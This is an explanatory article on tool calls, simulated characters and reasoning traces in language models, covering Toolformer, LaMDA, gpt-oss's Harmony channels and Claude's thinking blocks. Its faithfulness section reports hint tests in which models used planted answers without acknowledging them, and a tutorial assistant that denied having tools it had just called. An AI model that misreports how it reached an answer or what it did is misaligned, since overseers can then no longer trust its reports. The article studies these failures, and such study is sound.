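# Tool calls, simulated characters and reasoning traces in language models

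## Language models, the characters they write, and tool calls

A large language model is a neural network that estimates what is likely to follow any stretch of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude consist of a language model and surrounding software, which together extend a written dialogue between a user and an assistant, one short piece at a time. Many of these assistants also use tools. The network writes a request for a web search or a calculation, the software carries it out and pastes the result into the dialogue, and the network continues from there.

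People often describe the assistant as a character and the network as something closer to an author. Tool use doesn't fit this description neatly. A request to a calculator could be something the character does, as when a clerk in a novel uses an adding machine. It could also be part of how the text gets written, as when the novelist looks up a timetable so that the clerk catches the right train.

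### Predicting text and modelling its authors

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it, called the context. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

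Developers train such a network in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust its parameters until it predicts a vast collection of books, news articles, code and forum posts well. The result is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a reason for starting with prediction even though it is not the goal. A network needs the method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. In post-training, developers supply dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the parameters again, so that helpful and accurate Assistant turns become more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less so. The Assistant, with a capital letter, is the character in these dialogues. The product that a customer uses combines the network, software and character.

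Speakers already matter in pre-training, because the texts have many authors and the authors disagree. Andreas showed the effect with a toy encyclopedia whose contributors fell into three equal groups. One group believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article had no byline and a single author, who wrote only what he or she believed. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an author who believed everything. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state partway through an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles,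 it wrote like an A-type author 89% of the time.

The network's only task was to predict the next proposition. Nobody explicitly taught it about authors, but the writer's identity is the best clue to what comes next.

The toy case favours the thesis because those articles contain little else to learn. Andreas therefore also cites a 2017 experiment on real text, in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted the ratings of film reviews, which the network had never seen, with 92% accuracy. Forcing that neuron to an extreme value made the network write glowing or damning reviews. Andreas concludes from such results only that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs and aims, and that these representations steer the text that follows. Belief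 in A or B belongs to the particular author the network is modelling at the time, not to the network as a whole.

### Simulator and character

In 2022 an essayist who writes as janus distinguished the simulator from the simulacrum. The simulator is the trained network together with the procedure that samples tokens from it. A simulacrum, or character, is something the resulting text portrays, typically a person. The blog Astral Codex Ten explained the idea to general readers in January 2023, using Darth Vader as an example. A model playing Vader will threaten to destroy the user, and the same model playing a friendlier character will say it likes the user, but neither line reports an attitude of the network. On this reading, a model trained with human feedback is still simulating, but the training has narrowed its range to one character, the helpful assistant.

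A short story that a base model completed for Marks and colleagues illustrates the difference between a language model and the characters it writes. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's post. She does not know that David has been pursuing the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her chances slim. It makes sense to ask what David wants and whether he treated Linda fairly. The same questions have no obvious meaning when asked about the network, since it would have written a generous David if given a different opening. Marks and colleagues hold that the Assistant is the same sort of character, which post-training selects and refines. They call this hypothesis the persona selection model.

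Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used the distinction to explain chat assistants. Before the conversation, the software inserts a hidden preamble that, much like the opening of a play script, describes the assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say, so the system role-plays one. Unlike an actor who studies a single part in advance, a language model does not commit to one character. At any moment a range of characters is consistent with the text so far, and the range narrows as the dialogue goes on, which Shanahan and colleagues compare to improvised theatre.

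Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the assistant to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that answer, the assistant will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, because it had not settled on a particular object at the start. They add in a footnote that this flaw is easy to fix, for instance by letting the assistant record its object in a monologue that the user cannot see. A reasoning trace, the text that many current models write before they reply, can serve as that monologue.

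In this account, the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own, and there is no true voice behind the characters. But Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they allow that the line between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after post-training. More recent evidence suggests that the line is hard to see in behaviour. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned books and scripts into simulated story worlds and compared each decision a character made with what the same model produced without the persona. In three out of four decisions, the model's default was already one the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious and held back where the persona would have pressed on. A character's behaviour can therefore depend a good deal on the model that writes it, even when the character remains recognisable.

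An assistant that can use tools to send email or access a bank account has real effects while playing a character. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between role-playing an agent and being one then begins to look moot.

### A tool-using exchange as a single string

A network puts out only text, so something else has to act on it. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers, the rule reads: "The model never runs anything on its own." Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a blog tutorial with working code, divides the process into four steps:

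1. The software adds a description of each tool to the context: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format.
3. The software recognises the format and runs the matching function.
4. The software adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

The network keeps no memory between runs, so the software resends the whole conversation each time, including earlier calls and results. The model has only the inserted text to work from. The tutorial's thermometer tool isn't connected to a thermometer and always returns 25, so the assistant reports a temperature of 25°C. The model writes the content of the call itself. In Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a user asks for the temperature in Paris, and the model writes a call for "Paris, France" in Celsius, adding the country and inferring the unit.

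Suppose a user asks a model that has a multiplication tool to compute 2 × 3. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* contains this exchange in the format of Qwen3, an open-weight model. Its version has an empty reasoning trace and ends where the reply would begin, so the wording of those two parts is illustrative here. The rows, joined from top to bottom, form one continuous string.

| Part of the string | Content | Who wrote it |
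|---|---|---|
| User message | "What is 2 * 3?", between markers that open and close the user's turn | The user; the software added the markers |
| Cue | A marker that opens the assistant's turn | Software |
| Reasoning trace | "This is a product, so the multiply tool fits.", between thinking tags | Model |
| Tool call | `{"name": "multiply", "arguments": {"a": 2, "b": 3}}`, between tool-call tags, then a marker that ends the turn | Model |
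| Tool result | "6", between response tags, inside a new turn that carries the user's marker | Software |
| Cue | A marker that opens the assistant's turn | Software |
| Reply | "2 × 3 is 6.", then a marker that ends the turn | Model |

The model samples the trace, the call and the reply in the same way, token by token. Software uses only the markers around them to identify the call it should execute, the reply it should display and the trace it may hide. A stretch of text set apart by such markers is called a channel. Formats mark channels differently; OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, label each one by name. The tool's result appears in a turn marked as the user's, although neither the user nor the model wrote it.

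The software can also change what the model wrote. Qwen3's standard template drops the thinking tags from the earlier turn when a tool result follows. Hugging Face supplies a modified training template that is meant to leave earlier text unchanged. It also marks the spans the model should write, so that training can count errors only on those spans.

### Three ways for a call to lie outside the voice

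Text is in the character's voice when it reads as what the character says, thinks or does. People who say tool calls are outside that voice may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the reader never sees the call. That depends on the display, which a developer can change with a line of code. Not seeing the call is weak evidence about whose act it is, since characters in novels think and do things that nobody around them notices.

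They may mean that the character would not acknowledge the call as its own act. The evidence on this point is what the character says. In a sample response from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the sentence "I'll check the current weather in San Francisco for you" comes just before the call, so the Assistant clearly treats the look-up as its own act. In the Educated Guesswork tutorial, by contrast, a small model called the thermometer tool, then called a tool that turns on the heat, got an empty string back, and told the user that it had no access to external tools. After the tutorial's author changed the tool to return a sentence confirming that the heat was on, the assistant took credit for turning it on. Because the denial depended on such a small detail, it may be a mistake by the simulator more than a stable trait of the character. The tutorial's program also printed every call on the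 screen, so a character can deny a call even when the user can see it.

Or they may mean that the network internally treats the call differently from the character's speech. Settling this takes measurements inside the network, similar to those Andreas made with a classifier to recover the author of a toy article, because neither the text on the screen nor the character's own account is enough. Marks and colleagues leave a parallel question open about reasoning traces. Models may represent a trace as what the Assistant is thinking, or as a computation that merely helps to simulate the Assistant.

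### Faithfulness and the three records of an answer

A trace or explanation is faithful if it states the factors that produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, add that it must correctly describe how those factors relate to one another. It can be a simplified causal account and need not list every operation in the network. An explanation can be plausible, meaning fluent and persuasive, without being faithful. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, whose results vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, treats their validity as an open problem.

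Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements, which a school problem helps to explain. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Its trace works out the hypotenuse, 13 cm, and adds the sides to get 30 cm.

- Causal relevance: each step has to matter. If one can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step did no work.
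- Causal dependence: the answer has to come from the reasoning. If the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32 cm, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, the written steps are not the real reason for the answer.
- Completeness: the trace has to disclose every critical factor. A trace that puts the hypotenuse at 16 cm and then adds 13, with no word of a correction, leaves out the computation that supplied the right number.
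- Soundness: the reasoning should be correct by the standards of its field.

Barez and colleagues say all four requirements are necessary, but they also grant that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Researchers can test the other requirements by planting hints. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and other researchers have cautioned that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

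An answer that involves a tool call has three records: the call log, the reasoning trace and the computation inside the network. The software keeps the call log, which lists the calls it executed and what they returned. In the multiplication example, the log contains one call with the arguments 2 and 3, and the result 6. The log shows whether the call took place but not whether it affected the answer, because a language model can easily write "6" without help, and the log would look the same. The reasoning trace is the model's own text, which may or may not be a faithful account of how it reached the answer. The trace is also an input, since it becomes part of the context from which the network computes every later token. The computation inside the network consists of the numerical operations that turned the context into probabilities for each token of the reply. It is the most direct evidence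 of how the answer came about and the hardest to interpret, and outsiders can seldom examine it because many companies do not release their models' parameters.

This arrangement raises three questions. Is a tool call an act of the character, or only a step by which the simulator produces the character's words? How are the simulator and the character related, and do the character's traits appear only in the character's own lines? Does a reasoning trace show how the model reached its answer?

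## Toolformer: tool calls placed inside text by any author

Toolformer is a language model that inserts tool calls into ordinary prose. It is not a chat assistant. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) took GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, and trained it further on web pages to which they had added tool calls. The text around a call may come from an encyclopedia, a notice of opening hours or a personal blog. The writers of these texts didn't know about the calls, which makes Toolformer the clearest case of tool calls that no character makes.

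The model has five tools: a calculator for the four basic operations, a calendar that returns the date, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator into English, and a question-answering system that is itself a language model. A call consists of the tool's name and an input, followed by an arrow and the result, all inside square brackets. One of the sample outputs uses the calculator:

| Version | Text |
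|---|---|
| Without the call | Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test. |
| With the call | … 400 (or `[Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29]` 29%) passed the test. |

A speaker states the same figure in the same words in both versions, but only the version with the call shows where the figure came from. It includes the division and the calculator's answer, rounded to two decimals, which the network then turned into a percentage.

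Schick and colleagues print the tool calls inline and don't describe a step that removes them before a reader sees the text. They leave application developers to decide whether to remove them.

### How the model learned to place calls

Earlier systems learned tool use from large numbers of human annotations. Schick and colleagues wanted to avoid that cost, and also suspected that what seems useful to people may differ from what helps a model. Their method has the model annotate its own training text, and it runs in five steps.

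1. **Sample.** For each tool, the researchers wrote a prompt with a few sentences to which they had added calls, and had GPT-J do the same for a web text. A program computed the probability of a call starting at each position. By default it kept up to five positions where this exceeded 5%, and sampled up to five calls at each. For the text "Pittsburgh is also known as the Steel City", one candidate call asks what other name Pittsburgh has, and another asks which country it is in.
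2. **Execute.** The program ran every candidate and stored the results, here "Steel City" and "United States".
3. **Filter.** It kept a call only if the call and its result made the next few tokens easier for the model to predict. The question about the other name passes and the question about the country fails.
4. **Fine-tune.** The researchers inserted the surviving calls and results into the original texts and trained GPT-J on them with the usual next-token objective. Apart from the insertions, the texts stayed exactly as their authors wrote them.
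5. **Generate.** The trained model writes as usual until it produces the arrow. The software then interrupts it, runs the tool, inserts the result and the closing bracket, and lets the model continue.

The first step deliberately samples far more calls than are useful, and the method depends on the filter to remove the rest. Arize AI's *Toolformer*, a podcast interview with two of the researchers, Timo Schick and Thomas Scialom, includes an estimate that 90% to 99% of the sampled calls were useless, depending on the tool.

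### The filter, with a worked example

Let x₁ … xₙ be the tokens of a web text, let i be the position of a candidate call, and let z be some extra text placed in front. The filter uses a weighted loss:

Lᵢ(z) = − Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁ … xⱼ₋₁), summed over j = i, …, n

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The loss is low when the model predicts the author's words well. The weights w are proportional to max(0, 1 − 0.2t), where t is the distance from the call, and they add up to 1. The first token after the call gets a weight of 1/3, the next four get 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15, and all later tokens get zero, so a call can lower the loss only by helping the model predict those first five tokens.

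The filter compares two quantities:

Lᵢ⁺ = Lᵢ(call with its result)

Lᵢ⁻ = min( Lᵢ(nothing), Lᵢ(call without its result) )

The program keeps the call if Lᵢ⁻ − Lᵢ⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. Lᵢ⁻ is the smaller of the losses with no call and with a call but no answer, because the wording of a call can itself help predict what comes next. In their presentation slides, Schick and colleagues give the Pittsburgh question a loss of 2.5 with no call, 2.1 with the question alone and 0.8 with the answer, so the difference is 2.1 − 0.8 = 1.3. During filtering, the program puts the call before the whole text because GPT-J has not yet been trained on bracketed calls, and one in mid-sentence would disrupt its predictions.

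The default threshold is 1.0. The researchers lowered it to 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which yielded few usable calls. Even at 0.5, more than a million documents produced only 3,680 examples with calculator calls, and a threshold of 1.0 would have produced 994.

Suppose a web page contains the sentence about the 1,400 participants, and the program is testing the call for 400 / 1400. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights and the threshold are real. Assume "29" is a single token and the four tokens after it contribute 0.30 to the loss in every row.

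| Placed in front of the text | Invented probability of "29" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | ⅓ × 3.51 + 0.30 = 1.47 |
| The call without its result | 5% | ⅓ × 3.00 + 0.30 = 1.30 |
| The call with the result 0.29 | 60% | ⅓ × 0.51 + 0.30 = 0.47 |

The smaller of the first two losses is 1.30, so the gain is 1.30 − 0.47 = 0.83. This exceeds 0.5, so the filter keeps the call. A call for 1400 − 400 would return 1000, which is little help in predicting the percentage. If that result raised the probability of "29" only from 5% to 6%, the gain would be 0.06 and the filter would discard the call.

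If a call affects only the first token, its result must make that token about 4.5 times as likely for the call to pass at a threshold of 0.5, and about 20 times as likely at the default of 1.0. The invented call makes "29" twelve times as likely, so it passes at 0.5 but would fail at the default.

### Calls that serve the prediction

These formulas have no term for the author of the passage. The filter keeps a call because it improves the prediction of the next words, whether they come from a scientist, a shopkeeper or a character in a story. It does not test whether that person would have wanted to look anything up.

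Several of the calls that Schick and colleagues print with their scores show this. In a notice about opening hours, a calendar call between "Friday," and "March 10" returned "Today is Thursday, March 9, 2017" and scored 2.11, well above the threshold. The writer presumably knew which Friday the notice meant, but the network lacked that information, and the date made "March 10" easy to predict. The researchers took the date from the page's web address and used it as the tool's answer, so nobody had consulted a calendar at that point in the text.

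A personal anecdote also shows this gap, but here the writer obviously had information that the network lacked. The writer mentions "the last time I was with him", and after "with" GPT-J proposed asking the question-answering system who that was. The tool could not supply the answer. It returned "The Last Time", the score was −1.23, and the filter rejected the call.

Which calls are useful also depends on the network. The interview with Arize AI gives the example of Joe Biden's birthplace, which a model as large as GPT-3 may produce correctly without a call, whereas the much smaller GPT-J may need one. So the same sentence by the same author can gain a call with one network and not with another. We would expect this if the call is a step in how the simulator produces the author's words, rather than something the author does.

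The same interview also supports the opposite reading. One of the researchers describes written text as a log of thoughts that leaves out much of the context. Someone who answers a hard question may have used a calculator without mentioning it, and a model trained only on the answer has to predict the calculator's result without it. On this view, an inserted call restores a step that the author left out. That is plausible for the 29%, since somebody must have divided 400 by 1,400. But the filter cannot distinguish a restored step from an invented one. It accepted the calendar call in the opening-hours notice, although the notice's writer didn't need one.

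Toolformer also differs from the Assistant in Anthropic's weather example, who announces the look-up before making it. Toolformer adds calls to sentences that were already written, so the words after a call don't refer to it. Fine-tuning on these texts teaches the network to continue in the same way. This is good evidence that the calls lie outside the voice of the passage. Schick and colleagues took no measurements inside the network, so they did not test whether it also represents the calls differently from the surrounding prose.

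On two tests, most of the model's tool calls were due to a setting in the decoding program, which is part of the simulator. Ordinary greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the model starts a call only when that token is the opening bracket. Schick and colleagues instead had it start a call whenever the bracket was among the ten most likely tokens, and allowed at most one call per input to prevent endless loops. This raised the share of items with a call from 40.3% to 98.1% on T-REx, a test in which the model completes short factual statements, and from 8.5% to 100% on a set of web questions.

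With greedy decoding, the model made fewer calls but was somewhat selective about when to make them. It scored 44.3% on the T-REx items where it made no call, compared with 34.9% over all items with calls disabled, so it tended to skip the tool on items it could answer without it. This selectivity disappeared under the more permissive rule.

### Arithmetic with and without the calculator

Schick and colleagues tested the model on three collections of math word problems, ASDiv, SVAMP and MAWPS. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the researchers generally counted an answer as correct if the first number the model produced was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

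| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-J, trained further on the web text without calls | 9.6 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Toolformer with calls disabled | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

The comparison used the original GPT-3, without instruction training, which has 175 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as GPT-J. Toolformer scored higher than GPT-3 on all three sets and called the calculator on 97.9% of the problems.

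The most informative comparison is between Toolformer and the same network with calls disabled. The researchers disabled calls by setting the probability of the opening bracket to zero. Both versions have identical parameters, so the difference comes from the calls, which raised scores by a factor of between 2.7 and 4.7. Even without calls, Toolformer keeps some of its improvement over GPT-J. Schick and colleagues suspect that training on many calculations with their results made the network itself better at arithmetic. The scores are averages, so they don't show whether any particular answer depended on the number the tool returned. One can test this by making a calculator return a wrong number.

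Toolformer did not outperform GPT-3 on every task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 48.8% and GPT-3 scored 65.9%. Schick and colleagues blame the crude search engine and the model's inability to refine a query after a poor result. A tool helps to the extent that it makes up for something the model cannot do. When they later applied the method to LLaMA 7B, a stronger base model, they found that weak tools such as this search engine no longer helped.

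The added calls did not make the network worse at predicting ordinary text by many different authors. On held-out web pages, Toolformer with calls disabled had a perplexity of 10.5, where lower perplexity means less uncertainty about the next token. GPT-J had the same perplexity after training on Toolformer's training pages without the calls.

### LaMDA: outputs addressed to a toolset or to the user

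LaMDA, a dialogue system that Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues built at Google (*LaMDA*, 2022), handles tool calls differently from Toolformer. It marks each output of its research stage with a recipient. If the output begins with "TS", short for toolset, the software sends the rest to a calculator, a translator and a search system. If it begins with "User", the rest goes to the person in the conversation.

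The process begins with a draft, which in a conversation about the tennis player Rafael Nadal might give his age as 31. In the research stage, the model reads the conversation and the draft, and writes "TS, Rafael Nadal's age". The toolset runs the query on all three tools and returns an entry with the age 35. The model then either sends another query or writes a corrected line to the user, giving Nadal's age as 35. It repeats this step until it addresses the user, up to a limit, which was four in the published example.

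In that example, a user asks what LaMDA thinks of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft is enthusiastic and includes the claim that Gascoigne was one of the artists who inspired Miró. This is hardly possible, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. The research stage sent the same query about the two artists twice and received two different passages about Gascoigne, neither of which supported the claim. The final reply keeps the chatty tone but replaces that claim with another, that Gascoigne practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture, and links to the source. Users normally don't see the draft or the queries.

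Each LaMDA query therefore has an explicit recipient, whereas a Toolformer call only interrupts a passage. The label does not identify the sender, but the training data suggest who it is. Crowdworkers read LaMDA's statements, looked up the doubtful ones with the same toolset and rewrote them, and the model learned to imitate these corrections. When LaMDA searches, it is thus imitating people who checked its lines from outside the conversation, more like copy-editors than like a speaker who pauses to look something up.

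The instructions also told crowdworkers that claims about the persona LaMDA improvises needed no source. A statement such as "I baked three cakes last week" was exempt, but one about Julius Caesar's date of birth needed a source unless it was common knowledge. The toolset was therefore used to check what the character said about the world, so the character could still make up details of its own life.

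Schick and colleagues cite LaMDA as an example of the reliance on human annotation they wanted to avoid. LaMDA's designers collected 40,000 annotated dialogue turns to teach it when to search and how to use the results, so people decided which of its statements called for a search. For Toolformer's training data, Schick and colleagues instead used the model's own prediction loss to choose which calls to keep.

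### Limits of the case and later methods

Toolformer provides little direct evidence about the assistants of 2026. It has no continuing speaker to attribute a call to, so it cannot show whether a call belongs to a character when a character is present. The program samples each call independently, so the training data contain no cases in which one tool's result becomes another tool's input. The model also cannot browse search results or try a second query. Whether it called a tool was often sensitive to the exact wording of the input.

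All five tools also only return information. A division has no effect outside the text, so it is easy to treat it as nobody's act. According to the interview with Arize AI, tools that change something in the world would require much more care than these passive ones about which abilities a model receives. An email sent in the middle of a passage would raise the question of who is responsible for it, which a calculator call does not.

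Researchers studying how models store facts still put calls inside ordinary prose. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) added database look-ups to Wikipedia text and trained models on it from scratch. They excluded the returned facts from the loss so that the network would learn to look facts up instead of memorising them. A reference source supported 31.9% of the facts in biographies written by their 382-million-parameter model, compared with 14.0% for a model of the same size without look-ups.

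A successor, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), replaces the worded query with a single marker. When the model produces the marker, the software uses the network's internal state at that position, a list of numbers, to find a matching fact and insert it. As in Toolformer, the documents keep their original text. A list of numbers can't be in a character's voice, whereas a Toolformer query such as "Who was last time I was with?" at least has the form of a question that somebody might ask.

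*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) addresses the problem of figures given without a source. Its model queries a knowledge base, a structured store of facts, as it writes. The software encloses each fact it inserts in markers, so a reader can trace the fact to its entry. When the knowledge base has no answer, the software inserts a failure marker and the model relies on what it has memorised. In the test passages built from a general encyclopedic knowledge base, 22% of the tokens came directly from look-ups.

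For chat assistants, developers replaced Toolformer's filter with training on example tool-use dialogues, and then with reinforcement learning over whole sequences of calls. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) dates this shift to 2023 and 2024. The criterion for a good call also changed. One reward scheme described in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) scores the call's format, the choice of tool and the correctness of the arguments, instead of how much the call helps predict somebody else's next words. In a chat assistant, the call also falls within the turn of one speaker, the Assistant.

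## gpt-oss: tool calls and reasoning in separate labelled channels

In August 2025, OpenAI released two chat assistants, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, that sort what they write into labelled channels. Toolformer's calls could appear in the middle of text by any author, but the gpt-oss models make calls only in the assistant's messages. Anyone can download the models' parameters, so outsiders can read their unedited reasoning and measure the network's internal state, which they can't do with most commercial assistants.

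### The Harmony format

The labels belong to a format called Harmony. A conversation in Harmony is a series of messages, each with a header that names its role and, where needed, a channel and a recipient. In a guide for developers, OpenAI (2025) lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The list is also an order of authority, so an instruction from the developer outranks one from the user. The assistant's messages use three channels:

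- The final channel carries the reply.
- The analysis channel carries the reasoning trace. OpenAI tells developers not to show it to users, because it did not train this text to the same safety standards as the reply.
- The commentary channel carries calls to functions that the developer has defined. Occasionally the model also uses it for a preamble, a short plan addressed to the user before a series of calls.

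The software opens each assistant turn, but the model writes the channel's name, normally at the start of its output. To call a function, the model also writes a recipient in the header. The result comes back under the tool's name, whereas Qwen3's format puts it in a turn marked as the user's.

One of OpenAI's code samples sets up an assistant that must speak in riddles and has a weather tool. The sample ends before the assistant replies, so the riddle in the last row is invented.

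| Message | Content | Shown to the user | Kept after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | "Always respond in riddles", and a definition of the weather function | Normally not | Yes |
| User | "What is the weather in Tokyo?" | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant, analysis channel | The question again, then "We need to use get_current_weather tool." | No | No |
| Assistant, commentary channel, addressed to the weather function | `{"location": "Tokyo"}` | If the developer chooses | Yes |
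| Weather function, addressed to the assistant | `{"temperature": 20, "sunny": true}` | If the developer chooses | Yes |
| Assistant, final channel | "No cloud hides me over Tokyo, and I have warmed the air to 20 degrees. What am I?" | Yes | Yes |

Only the last message is a riddle. The reasoning trace refers to the user in the third person and the tool call is just data, so neither sounds like the riddler. Both could still belong to the character, since a riddler may well think in plain prose before speaking, but "We need to use" could just as easily be an author's planning note. OpenAI's staff wrote this sample by hand, so it illustrates the format and not the model's behaviour.

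### Calls inside the reasoning

Harmony splits tool calls between channels. OpenAI trained the models with two built-in tools, a web browser and a Python interpreter, which they normally call from the analysis channel. The standard description of the Python tool includes an instruction to use it "for internal reasoning" and a note that the user will not see the code. The tool is not meant for code that the user should see, such as code for a plot. Harmony therefore treats a Python calculation as part of the model's reasoning and separates it from calls to a developer's functions, such as a request for the weather.

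The channel a tool call goes in depends more on who supplied the tool than on what the call does. A browser search goes in the analysis channel even though it contacts outside websites, while a developer's function goes in commentary even if it only looks up the user's location. The channels therefore reflect how OpenAI's engineers organised the software, so they are weak evidence about whose act a call is.

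### Reasoning that later turns leave out

The software that resends the conversation also controls how much of its earlier reasoning the model can reread. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) says that after the model has written to the final channel, the software should drop all earlier analysis messages from the next turn, but it can keep function calls in commentary. If the assistant's last message was a tool call, the software should keep the analysis messages until the model replies in the final channel, because the model is still reasoning.

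In the Tokyo example, the trace is still in the model's context when the weather result arrives. If the user then asks about Osaka, the context includes the earlier question, the call, the result and the riddle, but no longer includes the sentence that explained the call.

More is lost with a Python call, because the rule covers all analysis messages and so, as worded, removes the call along with the reasoning around it. If a user asks in the next turn how the assistant got a number, the calculation is no longer in the model's context. This alone could lead an assistant to make a false claim about its tool use.

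Newer closed models often keep the earlier reasoning. OpenAI's commercial service passes reasoning from earlier turns to GPT-5.6 models by default, but not to models released before them. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the company's service likewise keeps earlier thinking for Claude Opus 4.5 and for models numbered 4.6 and higher, but strips it for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models.

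Within a single turn, both companies want developers to send the reasoning back with the tool's result. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* reports that doing so improved results on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by about 3% with the same prompt and set-up. The gain is small, but it suggests that the trace affects what the model does after the call.

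### Claude's thinking between tool calls

Claude's responses consist of blocks, which may hold thinking, a tool call or text for the user. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes a question followed by several calls and results as one assistant turn, which ends only when Claude completes its response. The results arrive in messages with the user role, but Anthropic treats them as part of one continuous flow of reasoning. When developers return a result, they must also send back the thinking blocks unchanged.

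Many Claude models can also think between tool calls, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a user has sold 150 units at $50 each and wants to compare the revenue with the monthly average. Claude uses a calculator, which returns 7,500, and then a database, which returns an average of 5,200.

Without interleaving, Claude thinks once at the start, makes both calls, and replies that the revenue is 44% above average. The call log shows where the $7,500 revenue and the $5,200 average came from, but neither the log nor the trace shows how Claude got 44%. With interleaving, Claude writes a thinking block after each result, and the last block calculates the 44% from the two figures. This makes the record more complete, though the network may not have arrived at 44% the way that block describes.

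Some recent Claude models also write progress updates, which are notes on what the model has just found and will do next. They come immediately before a tool call and address the person watching, much like Harmony's preambles. But Anthropic's software returns them in blocks of the type "thinking", and under one display setting developers cannot tell them from reasoning. Because one label can cover both private reasoning and remarks to the user, readers have to look at the text itself to tell whether it is in the Assistant's voice.

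### Summaries in place of the trace

Anthropic's service has no setting that returns Claude's raw reasoning. Recent models return empty thinking blocks by default, and developers who ask for text get a summary written by a different model. The reasoning model never receives the summary. OpenAI's closed models do not return their reasoning text either. OpenAI says that a summariser model writes the summaries in ChatGPT and also blocks harmful content.

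Anthropic encrypts the full trace and gives the developer a copy to send back. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the aim is to prevent distillation, in which others train their own models on Claude's reasoning without permission.

A reader trying to learn how a model solved a problem may therefore be studying text that the model did not write while solving it. The summary can be an inaccurate account of the trace, which can itself be an inaccurate account of the computation. If a researcher plants a hint, the model acknowledges it in the trace, and the summary omits that sentence, someone who sees only the summary would wrongly count the trace as unfaithful. Encryption also prevents researchers from changing a step in the trace to see whether the answer changes. They can do this with gpt-oss because they have the original text and control what goes back into the context.

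### Channels as a learned habit

The model learned in training to write its reasoning in the analysis channel and keep it out of the reply. Nothing in the network forces this separation. In *What Is Reasoning*, a programmer's account of such formats, Ronacher (2026) calls where the reasoning goes a learned convention.

Models do not always keep reasoning and tool calls separate. Ronacher has seen older models with thinking turned off reason inside tool calls, using a command-line tool to print their thoughts to a destination that discards everything it receives. Such a call would look like an ordinary action in the log, although it had no effect outside the text. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5, with thinking turned off, occasionally writes a tool call as plain text. Software that checks for calls only in the designated place will not execute it.

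According to Lambert's *Tool Use and Function Calling*, developers usually compute the training loss on both the assistant's tool calls and the rest of its output, but not on the tools' results.

The gpt-oss models sometimes call tools that nobody has defined. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) examined public logs in which gpt-oss-120b called an undefined file-editing tool, `apply_patch`, 860 times. Mavrin then gave gpt-oss-20b 651 pieces of reasoning from such logs, with no tool definitions. In 4.8% of cases it tried to run a command with `container.exec`, and in 3.4% it tried to list a folder with `repo_browser.print_tree`. Mavrin concludes that OpenAI trained the models with these tools and that the calls are habits from training, not hallucinations.

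Mavrin also asked the model to list its file-browsing tools. Across 160 answers, it gave more than 170 names, most of which appeared in under 2% of the answers. The table compares some of these names with the calls the model made in 1,201 other samples without tool definitions.

| Tool | Answers that mention it | Actual calls |
|---|---|---|
| `open_file` | 44.4% | 3 |
| `search` | 34.4% | 11 |
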